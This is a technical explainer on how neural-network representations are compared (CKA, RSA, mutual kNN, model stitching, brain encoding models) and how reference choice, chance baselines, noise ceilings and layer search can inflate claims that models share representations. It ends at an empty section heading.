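# How the choice of reference system biases claims that models share representations

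## What does it mean to say that models share a representation?

Representational similarity is the degree to which two systems, such as two artificial neural networks or a network and a brain, respond to the same inputs in the same pattern. Machine learning researchers measure it to find out whether networks that started from different random weights, or were trained on different data, develop similar representations. Neuroscientists use much the same tools to test whether a network is a good model of part of the brain.

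Many researchers accept the "universality hypothesis", which *What, Where, and How* (2026), a study of models that process computer code, describes as the view that "independently trained models converge to shared representations". In an early test, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (*Convergent Learning*, 2015) trained one image classifier four times from different random starting points and asked whether the four networks had learned the same features. The claim has since broadened, and *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (Simon, Kunin and colleagues, 2026) lists reports of similarity across architectures, training objectives, and even vision and language models. It calls the correspondence with brains controversial and says that researchers do not fully know in which settings networks converge, or how much.

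Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, count universality among the core hypotheses of mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to explain networks by their internal workings. If the hypothesis holds, an explanation of one network should help explain others. But *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) says that it "lacks operational specification", and this criticism seems fair. Anyone who wants to test the hypothesis has to decide what counts as the same representation and choose a reference system to compare a model with, which may be another network, a brain, a set of images or a baseline score.

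### Activations, and a rule for sameness

A neural network passes each input through a series of layers made up of units, and each unit outputs a number, called its activation. Recording the activations of a layer's p units for n inputs gives a matrix with n rows and p columns. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues, 2023), a survey of similarity measures, defines a representation as this matrix, which depends on the set of inputs as well as the layer. Measurements from a brain area form the same kind of matrix, with columns for neurons or for voxels, the small blocks of tissue that a brain scanner measures.

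Two networks can give the same answers but differ internally, so comparing their answers is not enough to show that they share a representation. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, hand-coded six networks that check whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. Four sort the list and two look for duplicates by counting. All the variants they generated from these six were at least 96% accurate, but the average agreement between the sorting and the counting networks was 0.01, on a scale where 1 means that two solutions cannot be distinguished by their representations alone.

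Unit 17 in one network need not correspond to unit 17 in another, so subtracting one matrix from the other is not a useful comparison. As Li and colleagues point out, anyone can shuffle the units in a layer, rearrange the outgoing weights to match, and get an equivalent network. Larger changes can also leave the output the same. *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues, 2019) notes that if the activations X feed into weights W, replacing X with XA and W with A⁻¹W, for any invertible matrix A, gives the next layer the same input.

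A comparison therefore needs a rule about which differences to ignore. If each input is a point in a space with one axis per unit, a strict rule allows only differences in the order of the axes. A looser rule also allows rotations and reflections of the whole cloud of points, and perhaps changes in its overall size. The loosest common rule allows any invertible linear map, which can stretch the cloud in some directions and squash it in others.

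Kornblith and colleagues reject the loosest rule, which ignores all invertible linear maps, even though the network's output can survive any such map. First, they argue that relative scale carries information, because training by gradient descent is sensitive to stretching and networks from different random starts resemble each other in their largest directions of variation. Second, when a layer has at least as many units as there are inputs, a measure that ignores all invertible linear maps gives the same score to all representations of full rank. With 1,000 photographs and 2,048 units, for example, a linear map can carry the 1,000 points exactly onto almost any other 1,000 points, so the measure can't distinguish the two sets.

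### Four claims of rising strength

"These models share a representation" can mean at least four things, and writers do not always say which.

In the weakest sense, two models share a representation if the same information can be decoded from both. A decoder is a simple classifier that takes activations as input. If one decoder can tell cats from dogs in network A and another can do so in network B, both networks carry the distinction, though they may arrange it very differently. Kriegeskorte and Kievit (2013), in *Representational geometry*, describe an example from human vision, in which Brouwer and Heeger scanned people who were looking at colors. Activity in V1, an early visual area, was enough to identify the color, but only V4, a later area, also had activity patterns whose arrangement followed the way people perceive colors.

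A stronger claim is that A maps linearly onto B, so that every unit of B is approximately a weighted sum of units of A. A linear decoder can then read from A whatever it can read from B. The reverse need not hold, because A may contain much that B lacks.

A still stronger claim is that distances among inputs agree, so that pairs of photographs close together in A are also close together in B, and pairs far apart in A are far apart in B. If all the distances match perfectly, one cloud of points is a rotated or mirrored copy of the other, apart from its position and overall size. This guarantees a linear map between the centered representations, whereas most linear maps do not preserve distances.

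The strongest claim is that individual features agree, so that a unit in one network has a counterpart in the other. Li and colleagues tested this by pairing units whose activations rose and fell together over a large set of images. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst about 0.3. Groups of units in different networks often spanned the same small subspace even though the individual units differed. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* similarly reports that the features of small language models from two training runs match only after a rotation. Because rotation preserves distances, evidence that distances agree doesn't establish that individual features do.

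All four claims are about what a layer contains, not how the network computes it. *What, Where, and How*, for instance, found that two code models had dedicated circuitry for the same concepts but processed them in different layers.

### Five ways to measure agreement

Let X be the matrix for the candidate, the model under study, and Y the matrix for the reference, with the same inputs in the same rows. We subtract each column's mean to center both clouds of points on zero.

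**Linear CKA** (centered kernel alignment) first computes how similar each input is to each other input within one system, as the matrix XXᵀ, and does the same for the other system with YYᵀ. The score is the cosine between the two matrices, treated as long lists of numbers:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle XX^{\top},\,YY^{\top}\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|\,\|YY^{\top}\|}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|}$$

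Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Kornblith and colleagues show that the second form equals the first. It adds up the squared covariances between every unit of one system and every unit of the other. The score runs from 0 to 1. Rotation and uniform scaling leave it unchanged, but a general linear map does not.

**RSA** (representational similarity analysis) comes from neuroscience. Kriegeskorte and Kievit describe it in three steps: record the activity pattern for each stimulus, compute a dissimilarity for every pair of stimuli, and correlate the two systems' lists of dissimilarities. In symbols,

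$$\mathrm{RSA}(X,Y)=\mathrm{corr}\big(d_X(i,j),\,d_Y(i,j)\big)\quad\text{over all pairs } i<j$$

The differences that RSA ignores depend on the distance d. With Euclidean distance, rotating a representation does not change the score, and neither does scaling it uniformly, because RSA correlates the two models' sets of distances. A popular alternative, one minus the correlation between two patterns, also ignores the average level of activity across units, but rotation can then change the score.

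**Mutual kNN** (k nearest neighbors) looks only at each input's closest neighbors. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, which argues that networks are converging on one shared model of reality, define it as the average overlap

$$m(X,Y)=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S_X(i)\cap S_Y(i)|}{k}$$

where S(i) is the set of the k inputs nearest to input i. For images and text, the n inputs are pairs of a picture and its caption. The measure ignores rotation, uniform scale, the order of the neighbors and everything outside the neighborhoods. Huh and colleagues chose it partly for that last reason: the exact similarity between an orange and Bill Gates, they write, may not be critical.

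**Model stitching** tests whether one network can use another's activations. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, introduced the stitching layer, a small trained map that joins the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, and named the results "Franken-CNNs". The network that supplies the activations is the source, and the one that uses them is the receiver. Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, freeze both networks, train only the stitching layer s, and calculate a penalty:

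$$\text{penalty}=\min_{s\in\mathcal{S}}\ \mathrm{Loss}\big(A_{>\ell}\circ s\circ r\big)-\mathrm{Loss}(A)$$

Here r is the source's representation, A is the receiver and A₍>ℓ₎ is its layers after layer ℓ. The family 𝒮 of permitted maps determines which differences between representations do not affect the result. If 𝒮 contains all rotations, for example, rotating r changes nothing. The maps have to stay simple, because a powerful stitching layer could learn the task by itself. The result is also unaffected by anything in r that the receiver does not need. Bansal and colleagues give the example of a representation with 1,000 extra coordinates of random noise, which would lower CKA although a stitching layer can discard them. The drawback is that the result depends on the task.

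**An encoding model** predicts brain responses from a model's activations, usually by ridge regression, a linear regression with a penalty on large weights. For the responses y of one voxel v,

$$\hat{y}_v=X\beta_v,\qquad \beta_v=\arg\min_{\beta}\ \|y_v-X\beta\|^2+\alpha\|\beta\|^2$$

The brain score is the correlation between predicted and measured responses to stimuli that the regression has not seen. *What Makes Linguistic Representations Good Models of High-Level Visual Perception* (2026) first compresses the activations to the components that hold 99% of their variance. It then fits a separate regression for each voxel on four fifths of the stimuli, predicts responses to the remaining fifth, and repeats this until every fifth has been predicted. Without the penalty α, applying any invertible linear map to the model's activations would leave the predictions unchanged. The penalty favors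 directions of large variance, so stretching the activations affects the predictions somewhat.

CKA, RSA and mutual kNN give the same number when X and Y are swapped, but stitching and encoding models may not. In stitching, a network may work well as a source for another network but badly as its receiver. When an encoding model uses regression to predict brain responses from a network's features, it can give a weight near zero to any feature the responses do not reflect. A high brain score therefore means that the network contains much of what the measured responses contain, but it is little evidence that those responses capture much of what is in the network.

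| Measure | What it ignores | Direction | Claim it bears on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Rotation, uniform scale | None | Distances agree |
| RSA | Uniform scale; rotation, if distances are Euclidean | None | Distances agree |
| Mutual kNN | Rotation, uniform scale, all but the nearest neighbors | None | Short distances agree |
| Stitching | Any map in the stitching family; whatever the receiver does not need | Source to receiver | A simple map exists, as far as the task requires |
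| Encoding model | Most linear maps of the model's activations | Model to brain | A linear map exists |

None of the five tests whether individual features agree. For that, researchers match units one by one, as Li and colleagues did.

The measures can give very different scores for the same two representations, all of them correct, because each tests for a different property. Suppose one network places four inputs at the corners of a square, and another places them at the corresponding corners of a rectangle ten times as long as it is wide. A linear map turns the square into the rectangle without error, so a plain regression gives a perfect score. Mutual kNN with k = 2 is also perfect, since every corner keeps its two nearest neighbors. Linear CKA is 0.71, and RSA, with Euclidean distances and an ordinary correlation, is 0.50.

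### Reference systems in an imagined study

Suppose a laboratory has trained a new image classifier, the candidate, and wants to show that the classifier represents objects as other good vision systems do. The laboratory's first reference is a stimulus set, say 1,000 photographs of single objects on plain backgrounds. Every later number depends on this set because each matrix has one row per photograph.

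Next, the laboratory chooses what to compare the classifier with. It might choose one well-known network and either compute CKA or stitch the two networks together. It might choose a brain and fit an encoding model to recordings from a monkey's inferior temporal cortex, a region that responds to objects. Or it might choose a group of models and measure how much of the classifier's structure appears across the group, as *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* (2026) does with 162 trained networks.

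A CKA score of 0.7 means little until the laboratory knows the null baseline, which is the score unrelated representations would get. For mutual kNN, the baseline is k/(n − 1), the average fraction of neighbors that two unrelated representations share by chance. With the four corners above and k = 2, this is two thirds, so the perfect score is much less impressive. With 10 neighbors among 1,000 images, the baseline is about 0.01.

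For other measures, researchers usually estimate the baseline by breaking the link between the two systems. *Misalignment Between Backpropagation and the Hierarchy of Brain Responses to Images* (2026) compares each voxel's score with 1,000 scores from shuffled labels. Shuffling shows whether two systems agree more than they would by chance, but not whether training produced the agreement. An untrained network is a better control for the effect of training because it processes the same photographs with a similar architecture. Bansal and colleagues stitched one into a trained network for this purpose, and *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models* uses untrained networks, raw pixels and random noise as controls.

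Researchers also need a ceiling, the score they will treat as full agreement. For brain data this is usually well below 1, because the same photograph evokes a slightly different response each time. *Accuracy of Noise Ceiling Estimators for Brain Scores* (2026) describes the noise ceiling as an upper bound on what any encoding model could score on a dataset. Computing it exactly would require the brain's noise-free response, which nobody has, so researchers estimate it from repeated presentations. Another option is to use the agreement between people as the ceiling. *Brain-LLM Alignment Tracks Training Data, Not Typology* (2026) does this, and reports both the raw correlation and the correlation divided by the ceiling. The choice of ceiling can greatly change the final figure. For example, a raw score of 0.3 is 75% of a ceiling of 0.4 but 50% of a ceiling of 0.6.

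The laboratory also has to choose which layers to compare, and this can introduce a less visible error. If the classifier has 12 layers and the well-known network has 24, there are 288 pairs to try, and the best of 288 noisy scores will look good even if the networks have nothing in common. This is an example of circularity, which means using the agreement under test to choose or build the reference, layers, stimuli or models that then measure it. Huh and colleagues chose layers this way when they compared vision and language models, keeping the maximum score across pairs of layers because it was hard to know beforehand where the alignment would occur. The laboratory could guard against the problem by choosing its layers on half of the photographs and reporting the score on the other half, or by also taking the best of 288 scores for the null baseline. The same problem would arise if it dropped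 the photographs on which the networks disagreed, or filled its reference group with models picked because they agreed with one another.

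## If two models match the same reference, do they match each other?

Researchers often compare a set of models with one reference, such as a well-known network or a brain, without comparing the models with each other. Two image classifiers that both score well against the reference may not resemble each other, because each may resemble the reference for a different reason. How much the two must have in common depends on the similarity measure and on how high the scores are.

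### A reference with two features

Suppose the reference has two units. Over the stimulus set, unit a follows the size of the object in a photograph and unit b follows its brightness. The two are uncorrelated and have equal variance. Model A has only the size feature, and model B has only the brightness feature.

To compute linear CKA, scale each unit so that its centered activations have a squared length of 1. The covariance between model A's one unit and the reference's two units is then 1 for size and 0 for brightness, so the numerator is 1. The denominator is 1 for model A times √2 for the reference. Writing R for the reference,

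$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,R)=\frac{1^2+0^2}{1\cdot\sqrt{2}}\approx 0.71,\qquad \mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=\frac{0^2}{1\cdot 1}=0$$

Model B also scores 0.71 against the reference, by the same calculation. Both models appear to agree fairly well with it, even though they have nothing in common with each other.

### How much a shared match guarantees

Because linear CKA is a cosine, each score corresponds to an angle. A score of 1 is an angle of 0°, 0.71 is 45° and 0 is 90°. Angles obey the triangle inequality, so the angle between models A and B cannot exceed the sum of their angles to the reference.

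To see what this means for the scores, split each model's list of similarities into a part that points along the reference's list and a leftover part at right angles to it. If A and B have CKA scores r_A and r_B with the reference, their score with each other is exactly

$$\mathrm{CKA}(A,B)=r_A r_B+u\sqrt{(1-r_A^2)(1-r_B^2)}$$

where u is the cosine between the two leftovers. Comparing each model with the reference gives no information about u, which can be as low as −1. In that worst case, two models that each score r with the reference score only 2r² − 1 with each other. Schubert (2021), in *A Triangle Inequality for Cosine Similarity*, derives this bound as a way to speed up database searches and shows that it is tight.

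The guarantee weakens quickly as the scores with the reference fall. If two models each score 0.99 with the reference, their CKA with each other must be at least 0.96. Two scores of 0.9 guarantee only 0.62, and two scores of 0.8 guarantee 0.28. At 0.71 or below there is no guarantee, as in the example above. To guarantee a CKA of at least 0.9 between two models, both would need to score about 0.975 with the reference.

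Ordinary representations can produce the worst case. Suppose both models encode size and brightness, but size has 2.9 times the variance of brightness in model A, and brightness has 2.9 times the variance of size in model B. Each model then has a CKA of 0.90 with the reference and 0.62 with the other model. A linear map converts either model's representation into the other's without error, so the lower score reflects a difference in the features' relative variance, not in the information the models encode.

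Setting u to 1 gives the highest score the two models could have with each other. If their scores with the reference are equal, this maximum is 1, so even two models that match the reference badly may be identical. If one scores 0.9 and the other 0.5, the maximum is 0.83. Scores with a single reference can therefore prove that two models differ, but can prove them similar only when both scores are very high.

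The same reasoning applies to RSA, because a correlation is a cosine once the means are subtracted. It also applies to brain scores for each voxel. If two models each predict a voxel's responses with a correlation below 0.71, their predictions may be uncorrelated with each other. Mutual kNN has a different bound. Two models that each share 90% of the reference's nearest neighbors must share at least 80% with each other, while two that each share half may share none.

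### Regression in both directions

With regression, the two-feature example gives different results in each direction. The reference predicts model A perfectly, because it contains everything that A contains. Model A predicts the size unit of the reference perfectly and the brightness unit not at all, which is half of the reference's variance. The full set of results, as shares of the variance of the target (the system being predicted), is:

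| Source | Target: reference | Target: A | Target: B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |

Predicting each model from the reference would give both models perfect scores, and predicting the reference from each model would give both 0.5. Neither result would show that A and B are unrelated.

Two models can both predict the reference perfectly and still predict each other poorly. Suppose the reference contains only size and brightness, and each model contains these two features plus eight others, all with equal variance. If the eight other features in one model are uncorrelated with those in the other, each model predicts only 20% of the other's variance. However, if model A predicts the reference perfectly and the reference predicts model B perfectly, then A predicts B perfectly, because one linear map followed by another is also a linear map.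 Drawing this conclusion requires measuring how well the reference predicts B, but brain studies usually measure only how well each model predicts the brain.

Muzellec and Kar (2025), in *Reverse Predictivity*, added the reverse direction by predicting the units of vision models from recordings in macaque inferior temporal cortex. Predictions from one monkey to another were about equally accurate in both directions, but predictions between models and monkeys were not. *Bidirectional Representational Alignment Between Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (Kostousov, Kaushik and Laschowski, 2026) reports that activity at 168 recording sites in monkeys viewing 3,200 images explained, on average, only 12% of the variance of the units in one image model trained without labels.

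Muzellec and Kar take the symmetry between monkeys as evidence that models and brains differ. This seems plausible, but the small size of the recordings may also contribute. A linear regression from 168 sites can reproduce at most 168 independent directions of variation in a model, however similar the two systems are. Consistent with this, when Kostousov and colleagues changed the training so that the model's variance fell into fewer directions, the share of that variance that the brain recordings explained rose from 12% to as much as 29%, while the model's prediction of the brain became slightly worse.

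Models with the same score can also recover different parts of a real brain's responses, much as A and B do in the example. Nakamura, Nakai and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prediction Accuracy*, used brain scans of eight people who had viewed the same 515 photographs several times. For each visual area, they identified the response patterns that recurred across repeated viewings and measured how much of each pattern a model's predictions contained. They compared trained networks with untrained networks of the same design and found 29 pairs whose accuracy differed by no more than 0.01. In 23 of these pairs, the two networks differed more in how much of the recurring patterns they recovered than 90% of equally accurate pairs of human brains did. The trained network usually recovered more. The study covered only early and intermediate visual areas, where comparing accuracy often failed to reveal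 a difference caused by training.

### Distances that obey the triangle inequality

Researchers often turn CKA into a distance by subtracting it from 1. In the two-feature example, this puts each model 0.29 from the reference and the two models 1 apart. The distance between A and B is then greater than the sum of their distances to the reference, which cannot happen with ordinary distances.

*Generalized Shape Metrics on Neural Representations* (Williams, Kornblith and colleagues, 2021) defines a family of measures that avoid this problem. Each measure must be zero only for representations that count as equivalent, be the same in both directions, and obey the triangle inequality. Regression fails the second requirement, and CKA and RSA in their usual forms fail the third.

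One of their shape metrics works as follows. Center both representations and scale them to the same overall size. Rotate or reflect one cloud of points until it fits the other as closely as possible, then measure the angle that remains:

$$\theta(X,Y)=\min_{Q}\ \arccos\frac{\langle X,\,YQ\rangle}{\|X\|\,\|Y\|}$$

Here Q can be any rotation or reflection. If one network has fewer units, researchers can add columns of zeros to its matrix. The permitted maps must preserve distances, and each must have an inverse that is also permitted. This makes fitting X to Y equivalent to fitting Y to X. Restricting Q to reorderings of the units gives a stricter metric. Stretching the data first, so that all directions have equal variance, gives a looser metric that ignores invertible linear maps. CKA becomes a metric if researchers report its angle, arccos(CKA), instead of the score.

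In the two-feature example, both the shape metric and the CKA angle put each model 45° from the reference and the models 90° apart. The two distances to the reference add up to 90°, the largest distance possible on this scale, which makes it easier to see how weak the evidence is that the models match each other. Using a metric lets a reader calculate the guarantee by adding two distances, but it doesn't make the guarantee stronger.

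The difference also affects real analyses, particularly those that sort many systems into groups. A clustering method may put A and B together because both are close to a third system, which makes sense only if two systems close to a third are also somewhat close to each other. Williams and colleagues compared 48 regions of the mouse brain using a standard form of RSA, and 14 of the 1,128 pairs violated the triangle inequality at least once. Violations were more common among artificial networks. With a measure based on average correlations, about 10% of 100,000 pairs of first-layer representations violated it. Replacing that measure with a proper metric also changed how the mouse brain regions clustered. Williams and colleagues acknowledge, however, that the geometry of a representation may be only loosely tied to how a network solves its task.

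### When simple features decide the score

Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) show in *Representation biases* how weak that link can be. They discuss small networks that receive a list of binary inputs and compute known functions of them. An easy function might return the value of one input, while a hard one might return whether the sum of four other inputs is odd, which no single input helps to predict. The researchers can check that a network has learned a function by testing it on new inputs, so they know which networks compute the same thing.

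One network learned an easy and a hard function together and made no errors on either. In its last layer before the output, the easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance and the hard feature for about 5%, but the network still used the hard feature. In the earlier experiments on which the paper draws, Lampinen, Chan and Hermann (2024, *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more*) shifted the activations along the direction of the hard feature. This reversed the network's answers on the hard task and left its answers on the easy task unchanged.

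Under RSA, networks trained on both tasks looked very similar to networks trained only on the easy task and very different from networks trained only on the hard one. Networks trained only on the hard task did not look especially similar even to each other.

Another comparison used networks that had learned either several easy tasks or several hard tasks from the same inputs, with five networks for each combination of tasks. The easy-task networks matched the hard-task networks better than the hard-task networks matched each other. Using RSA to rank networks against one hard-task reference would therefore have placed an easy-task network above other hard-task networks, even though its representations do not solve the hard tasks.

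The order in which networks learn features seems to be one of two main causes of the imbalance in variance. Networks usually learn simple features earlier, and features learned earlier tend to take up more of the representation. In the 2024 experiments, the easy feature's variance kept growing long after the network had learned it, especially while performance on the hard feature was improving fastest. When the network was trained on the hard feature first, the gap narrowed but did not close.

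Second, networks can represent a complex feature in more ways than a simple one. Consider a network that must report whether exactly one of two inputs is on. It could combine "at least one" and "both", or it could combine "only the first" and "only the second". The two methods produce different patterns of activity, and no linear map turns one set fully into the other. A simple feature has essentially one natural form, up to a linear map. Two networks can therefore solve the same hard task with representations that don't match, even though their simple features do. When the researchers trained the hard feature first and also counted every pattern in its inputs that the network might have used, the gap disappeared.

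The measures then enlarge any imbalance. Linear CKA adds up squared covariances, so a shared feature's contribution is proportional to the product of its variances in the two networks. If an easy feature accounts for 50% of the variance in both networks and a hard feature accounts for 5%, the easy one contributes 100 times as much to the numerator, and losing the hard one completely would hardly change the score.

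Regression onto individual units has a similar weakness, because it also rewards a model for explaining variance. *Not all solutions are created equal* (2026) reports a related result for linear networks. How well one network's hidden layer predicted another's depended mainly on whether their representations were specific to the task, and only slightly on whether the networks computed the same function.

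These networks are small and their tasks are artificial, and the bias does not always favor the simple feature. Lampinen, Chan and Hermann found similar patterns in transformers and in some image networks. But residual networks, a common design for image recognition, represented shape more strongly than color in pictures of single objects, even though they learned shape more slowly. The word "bias" is also open to question. Lampinen and colleagues point out that the network trained on both tasks resembles the easy-task network because the two do share a computation. It would still be wrong to infer that they share all of it, or that a low score means two networks compute different things.

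### Using every system as the reference

The most direct remedy is to compare the models with each other as well as with the reference. A laboratory with ten models and one brain might normally report ten scores. Comparing every pair of systems gives 55 scores with a symmetric measure such as CKA, or 110 with regression or stitching, which need a score in each direction. In the two-feature example, the full table shows the score of zero between A and B, which can't be seen from the comparisons with the reference.

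Such a table also shows whether a ranking depends on the choice of reference. If model A ranks first when the brain is the reference but near the bottom when any other model is, its success is specific to that brain or to how researchers measured it. However, the number of comparisons grows quickly. The 2,000 artificial networks that Williams and colleagues analyzed form almost two million pairs, even before counting different layers. If researchers choose the best-matching layers separately for each pair, chance also inflates every score in the table.

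Scores in different columns may not be comparable. Noise lowers every score in a brain's column, and a model with many independent features is harder to predict than one with few. A feature that dominates responses to the shared stimuli can also raise every score in the table.

A table of pairwise similarities can be uniform even when no feature is common to all the models. For example, three models could each contain two of three uncorrelated features with equal variance: model A has the first and second, model B the second and third, and model C the third and first. Every pair has a CKA of 0.5, and each model predicts half the variance of each of the others, yet no feature is present in all three. Pairwise agreement therefore doesn't establish universality in the sense that all models share a common part. To test for that, researchers have to look for the common part itself. One approach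 is to average the models into a consensus, though this has its own problems.

A full table would not have corrected the comparison of easy and hard tasks either. It would have shown that the hard-task networks matched each other poorly, but not that they computed the same functions. Lampinen and colleagues doubt that a new measure alone would solve this. Cosine distances gave similar results to Euclidean ones, and a measure that ignored variance would give equal weight to the many directions that are only noise. They recommend describing a system's behavior as completely as possible, then altering its activations to find which features produce that behavior. But researchers usually use the same variance-based methods to choose which features to alter, so these experiments can also miss weakly represented features.

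## What does a high CKA score against another network show?

Two layers with unrelated activations can score 0.9 on linear CKA, the standard way to compare the layers of two networks, if they have many more units than the stimulus set has inputs. A score of 0.9 therefore doesn't by itself show that two layers agree almost completely.

### Why unrelated representations score above zero

CKA compares two lists of similarities, the entries of XXᵀ and YYᵀ. Both lists include each input's similarity to itself, which is always positive and usually large. These self-similarities occupy the same positions in both lists, so they raise the cosine even when nothing else matches.

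Suppose two layers have d units each, the stimulus set has n inputs, and every activation is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean 0 and variance 1. An input's similarity to itself is the sum of d squared activations, or about d. The similarity between two different inputs is the sum of d products that are equally likely to be positive or negative, so it averages 0, and its square averages d.

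Each list therefore contains n self-similarities of about d and roughly n² other entries whose squares average d. Multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results gives about nd² from the self-similarities, while the other products cancel out on average. The squared length of each list is about nd² + n²d. The cosine is then

$$\mathrm{CKA}\approx\frac{nd^2}{nd^2+n^2d}=\frac{d}{n+d}$$

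With 0.19 units per input, unrelated layers score about 0.16. With one unit per input they score 0.50, and with eight units per input 0.89. For layers of different widths d₁ and d₂, Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, give the baseline as

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1+n/d_1)(1+n/d_2)}}$$

In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) demonstrated the effect with random numbers. They compared one random 1,024-by-1,024 matrix with others that had between 10 and 250,000 columns. CKA rose steadily with the number of columns, from 0.07 to 0.71 according to the formula.

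Units in real networks are correlated, so a baseline based on a layer's width is too high. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) relates the baseline to the layer's effective dimension, or participation ratio. This is (Σλ)²/Σλ², where the λs are the variances along the layer's principal directions. It equals the layer's width, d, when all directions have the same variance and approaches 1 when one direction has nearly all of it. Two layers with 8,192 units but an effective dimension of 100 would have a baseline of about 0.09 on 1,024 inputs, rather than the 0.89 implied by their width.

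Width still matters in practice. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) compared image models from two families on the same 1,024 images. Models in a family differed in width but shared their architecture, training data and objective. The score a pair could reach by chance rose with the pair's combined width (correlation 0.88).

The inflation also affects layers that really do share something. Suppose two layers would have a CKA of 0.25 if researchers could show them an unlimited number of inputs. With Gaussian activations, the expected score on n inputs is about (d + 0.25n)/(d + n):

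| Units per input | Unrelated layers | Layers with a true CKA of 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.37 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.89 | 0.92 |

The score of 0.92 in the last row is only 0.03 above what unrelated layers would get, although it looks like strong agreement. Gröger and colleagues prove that in this setting the score approaches 1 as the layers get wider, whatever the true value.

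### Leaving out the self-similarities

The most direct remedy is debiased CKA, which drops the entries that cause the problem. It sets the diagonals of XXᵀ and YYᵀ to zero, re-centers both matrices to allow for the missing entries, and takes the cosine as before. Unrelated layers then score 0 on average, and a score can be slightly negative. Kornblith and colleagues added this correction to a later version of their paper, but Murphy and colleagues point out that ordinary CKA continued to appear in publications.

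Choosing between ordinary and debiased CKA can change a study's conclusion. Murphy and colleagues compared two image networks with brain scans of three people who had viewed 720 kinds of object. Ordinary CKA hardly fell when they shuffled the scans so that each brain response was paired with the wrong picture. Debiased CKA was zero for the shuffled scans and slightly positive for the correct pairing. Only the debiased scores clearly showed early visual areas matching early network layers and later areas matching later layers. With magnetic recordings of brain activity, no agreement remained after debiasing.

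*The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (2026) studies the average of a language model's activations over the text it generates, and reports that adding random noise to these averages increased ordinary CKA. Noise spreads the variance over more directions, which raises the effective dimension and therefore the baseline. For this reason, the paper uses debiased CKA as its main measure.

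Debiasing corrects for having too few inputs. It does not correct for having recorded too few units, which is the usual situation in a brain. Chun and colleagues show that debiased CKA then comes out too low, by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{f_a f_b}},\qquad f=1+\frac{\gamma-1}{Q}$$

where each system has its own value of f, γ is the effective dimension of the full system and Q is the number of units recorded from it. If two identical systems have an effective dimension of 300 and researchers record 200 units from each, the expected score is about 0.40 instead of 1. Murphy and colleagues had inferred from random matrices that debiased CKA no longer depends on the number of units. Chun and colleagues reply that this is true only when the real similarity is zero.

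Chun and colleagues therefore derived an estimator that corrects for both kinds of sampling. They tested it on two separate sets of electrodes in the same area of one monkey's brain, where the true CKA should be 1 on average. The ordinary and debiased scores fell well short of 1 and depended on the number of electrodes, while the new estimate was close to 1 even with few electrodes.

This second correction makes sense when the recorded units are a sample from a larger population. It is less clearly right when researchers have recorded every unit in a network layer, because the estimator discounts variation confined to single units. Gröger and colleagues simulated two systems that shared a signal but had independent noise in every unit. The estimator's score stayed near its maximum, far above debiased CKA.

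### Taking the best of many layer pairs

Researchers who search many pairs of layers and report only the best score inflate the result a second time. Gröger and colleagues show that the expected maximum chance score is at most μ plus a constant times σ√(log M), where M is the number of pairs, μ is the average chance score and σ is a measure of its spread. In their simulations of unrelated networks with eight units per input, the best score was higher with 128 layers than with two.

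Picking the highest CKA score from many layer pairs inflates the result by an amount that depends on how much scores vary by chance. With Gaussian activations and 1,024 inputs, the standard deviation of CKA for unrelated layers is only about 0.001, so the highest score among 10,000 pairs would be less than 0.01 too high. With 100 inputs, it could be about 0.05 too high.

Searching for the layer pair with the highest CKA probably inflates the score more when the pairs have different baselines, because the maximum then tends to come from the pair with the highest baseline. Larger models have more and wider layers, so a plot of maximum CKA against model size can slope upward even if the models share no representations.

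### Calibrating against shuffled inputs

Gröger and colleagues propose a correction that works for any similarity measure. They first compute the score s for the two layers. They then shuffle the rows of one matrix, so that the activations for one input line up with those for another, and compute the score again. Shuffling preserves each layer's geometry and removes only the pairing between the layers.

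Repeating this 200 times gives 200 chance scores. The method sorts them together with the real score and takes the 191st of the 201 values as a threshold τ, which corresponds to a 5% significance level. The calibrated score is

$$s_{\mathrm{cal}}=\max\left(\frac{s-\tau}{1-\tau},\,0\right)$$

Calibration sets any score at or below the threshold to 0 and leaves a perfect score at 1. In the Gaussian example, it turns 0.37, 0.63 and 0.92 into approximately 0.25, the true value in all three cases. It needs no formula for the baseline, so it is useful for measures that have no debiased version. Gröger and colleagues found that it closely matched debiasing for CKA on a single pair of layers.

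When a study reports the highest score among many layer pairs, the method calibrates that maximum. It applies the same shuffle to all the layers of one model, recomputes the score for every pair, and records the highest. Repeating this gives a set of maxima produced by chance, and the real maximum has to exceed a threshold set from them. Calibrating each pair separately and then taking the maximum is not enough, because the search can still select a pair that scored high by chance.

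In simulations with unrelated data, calibrated scores rose above zero no more than 5% of the time, as intended. The method also detected shared signals more often as they grew stronger.

### The test on 204 pairs of models

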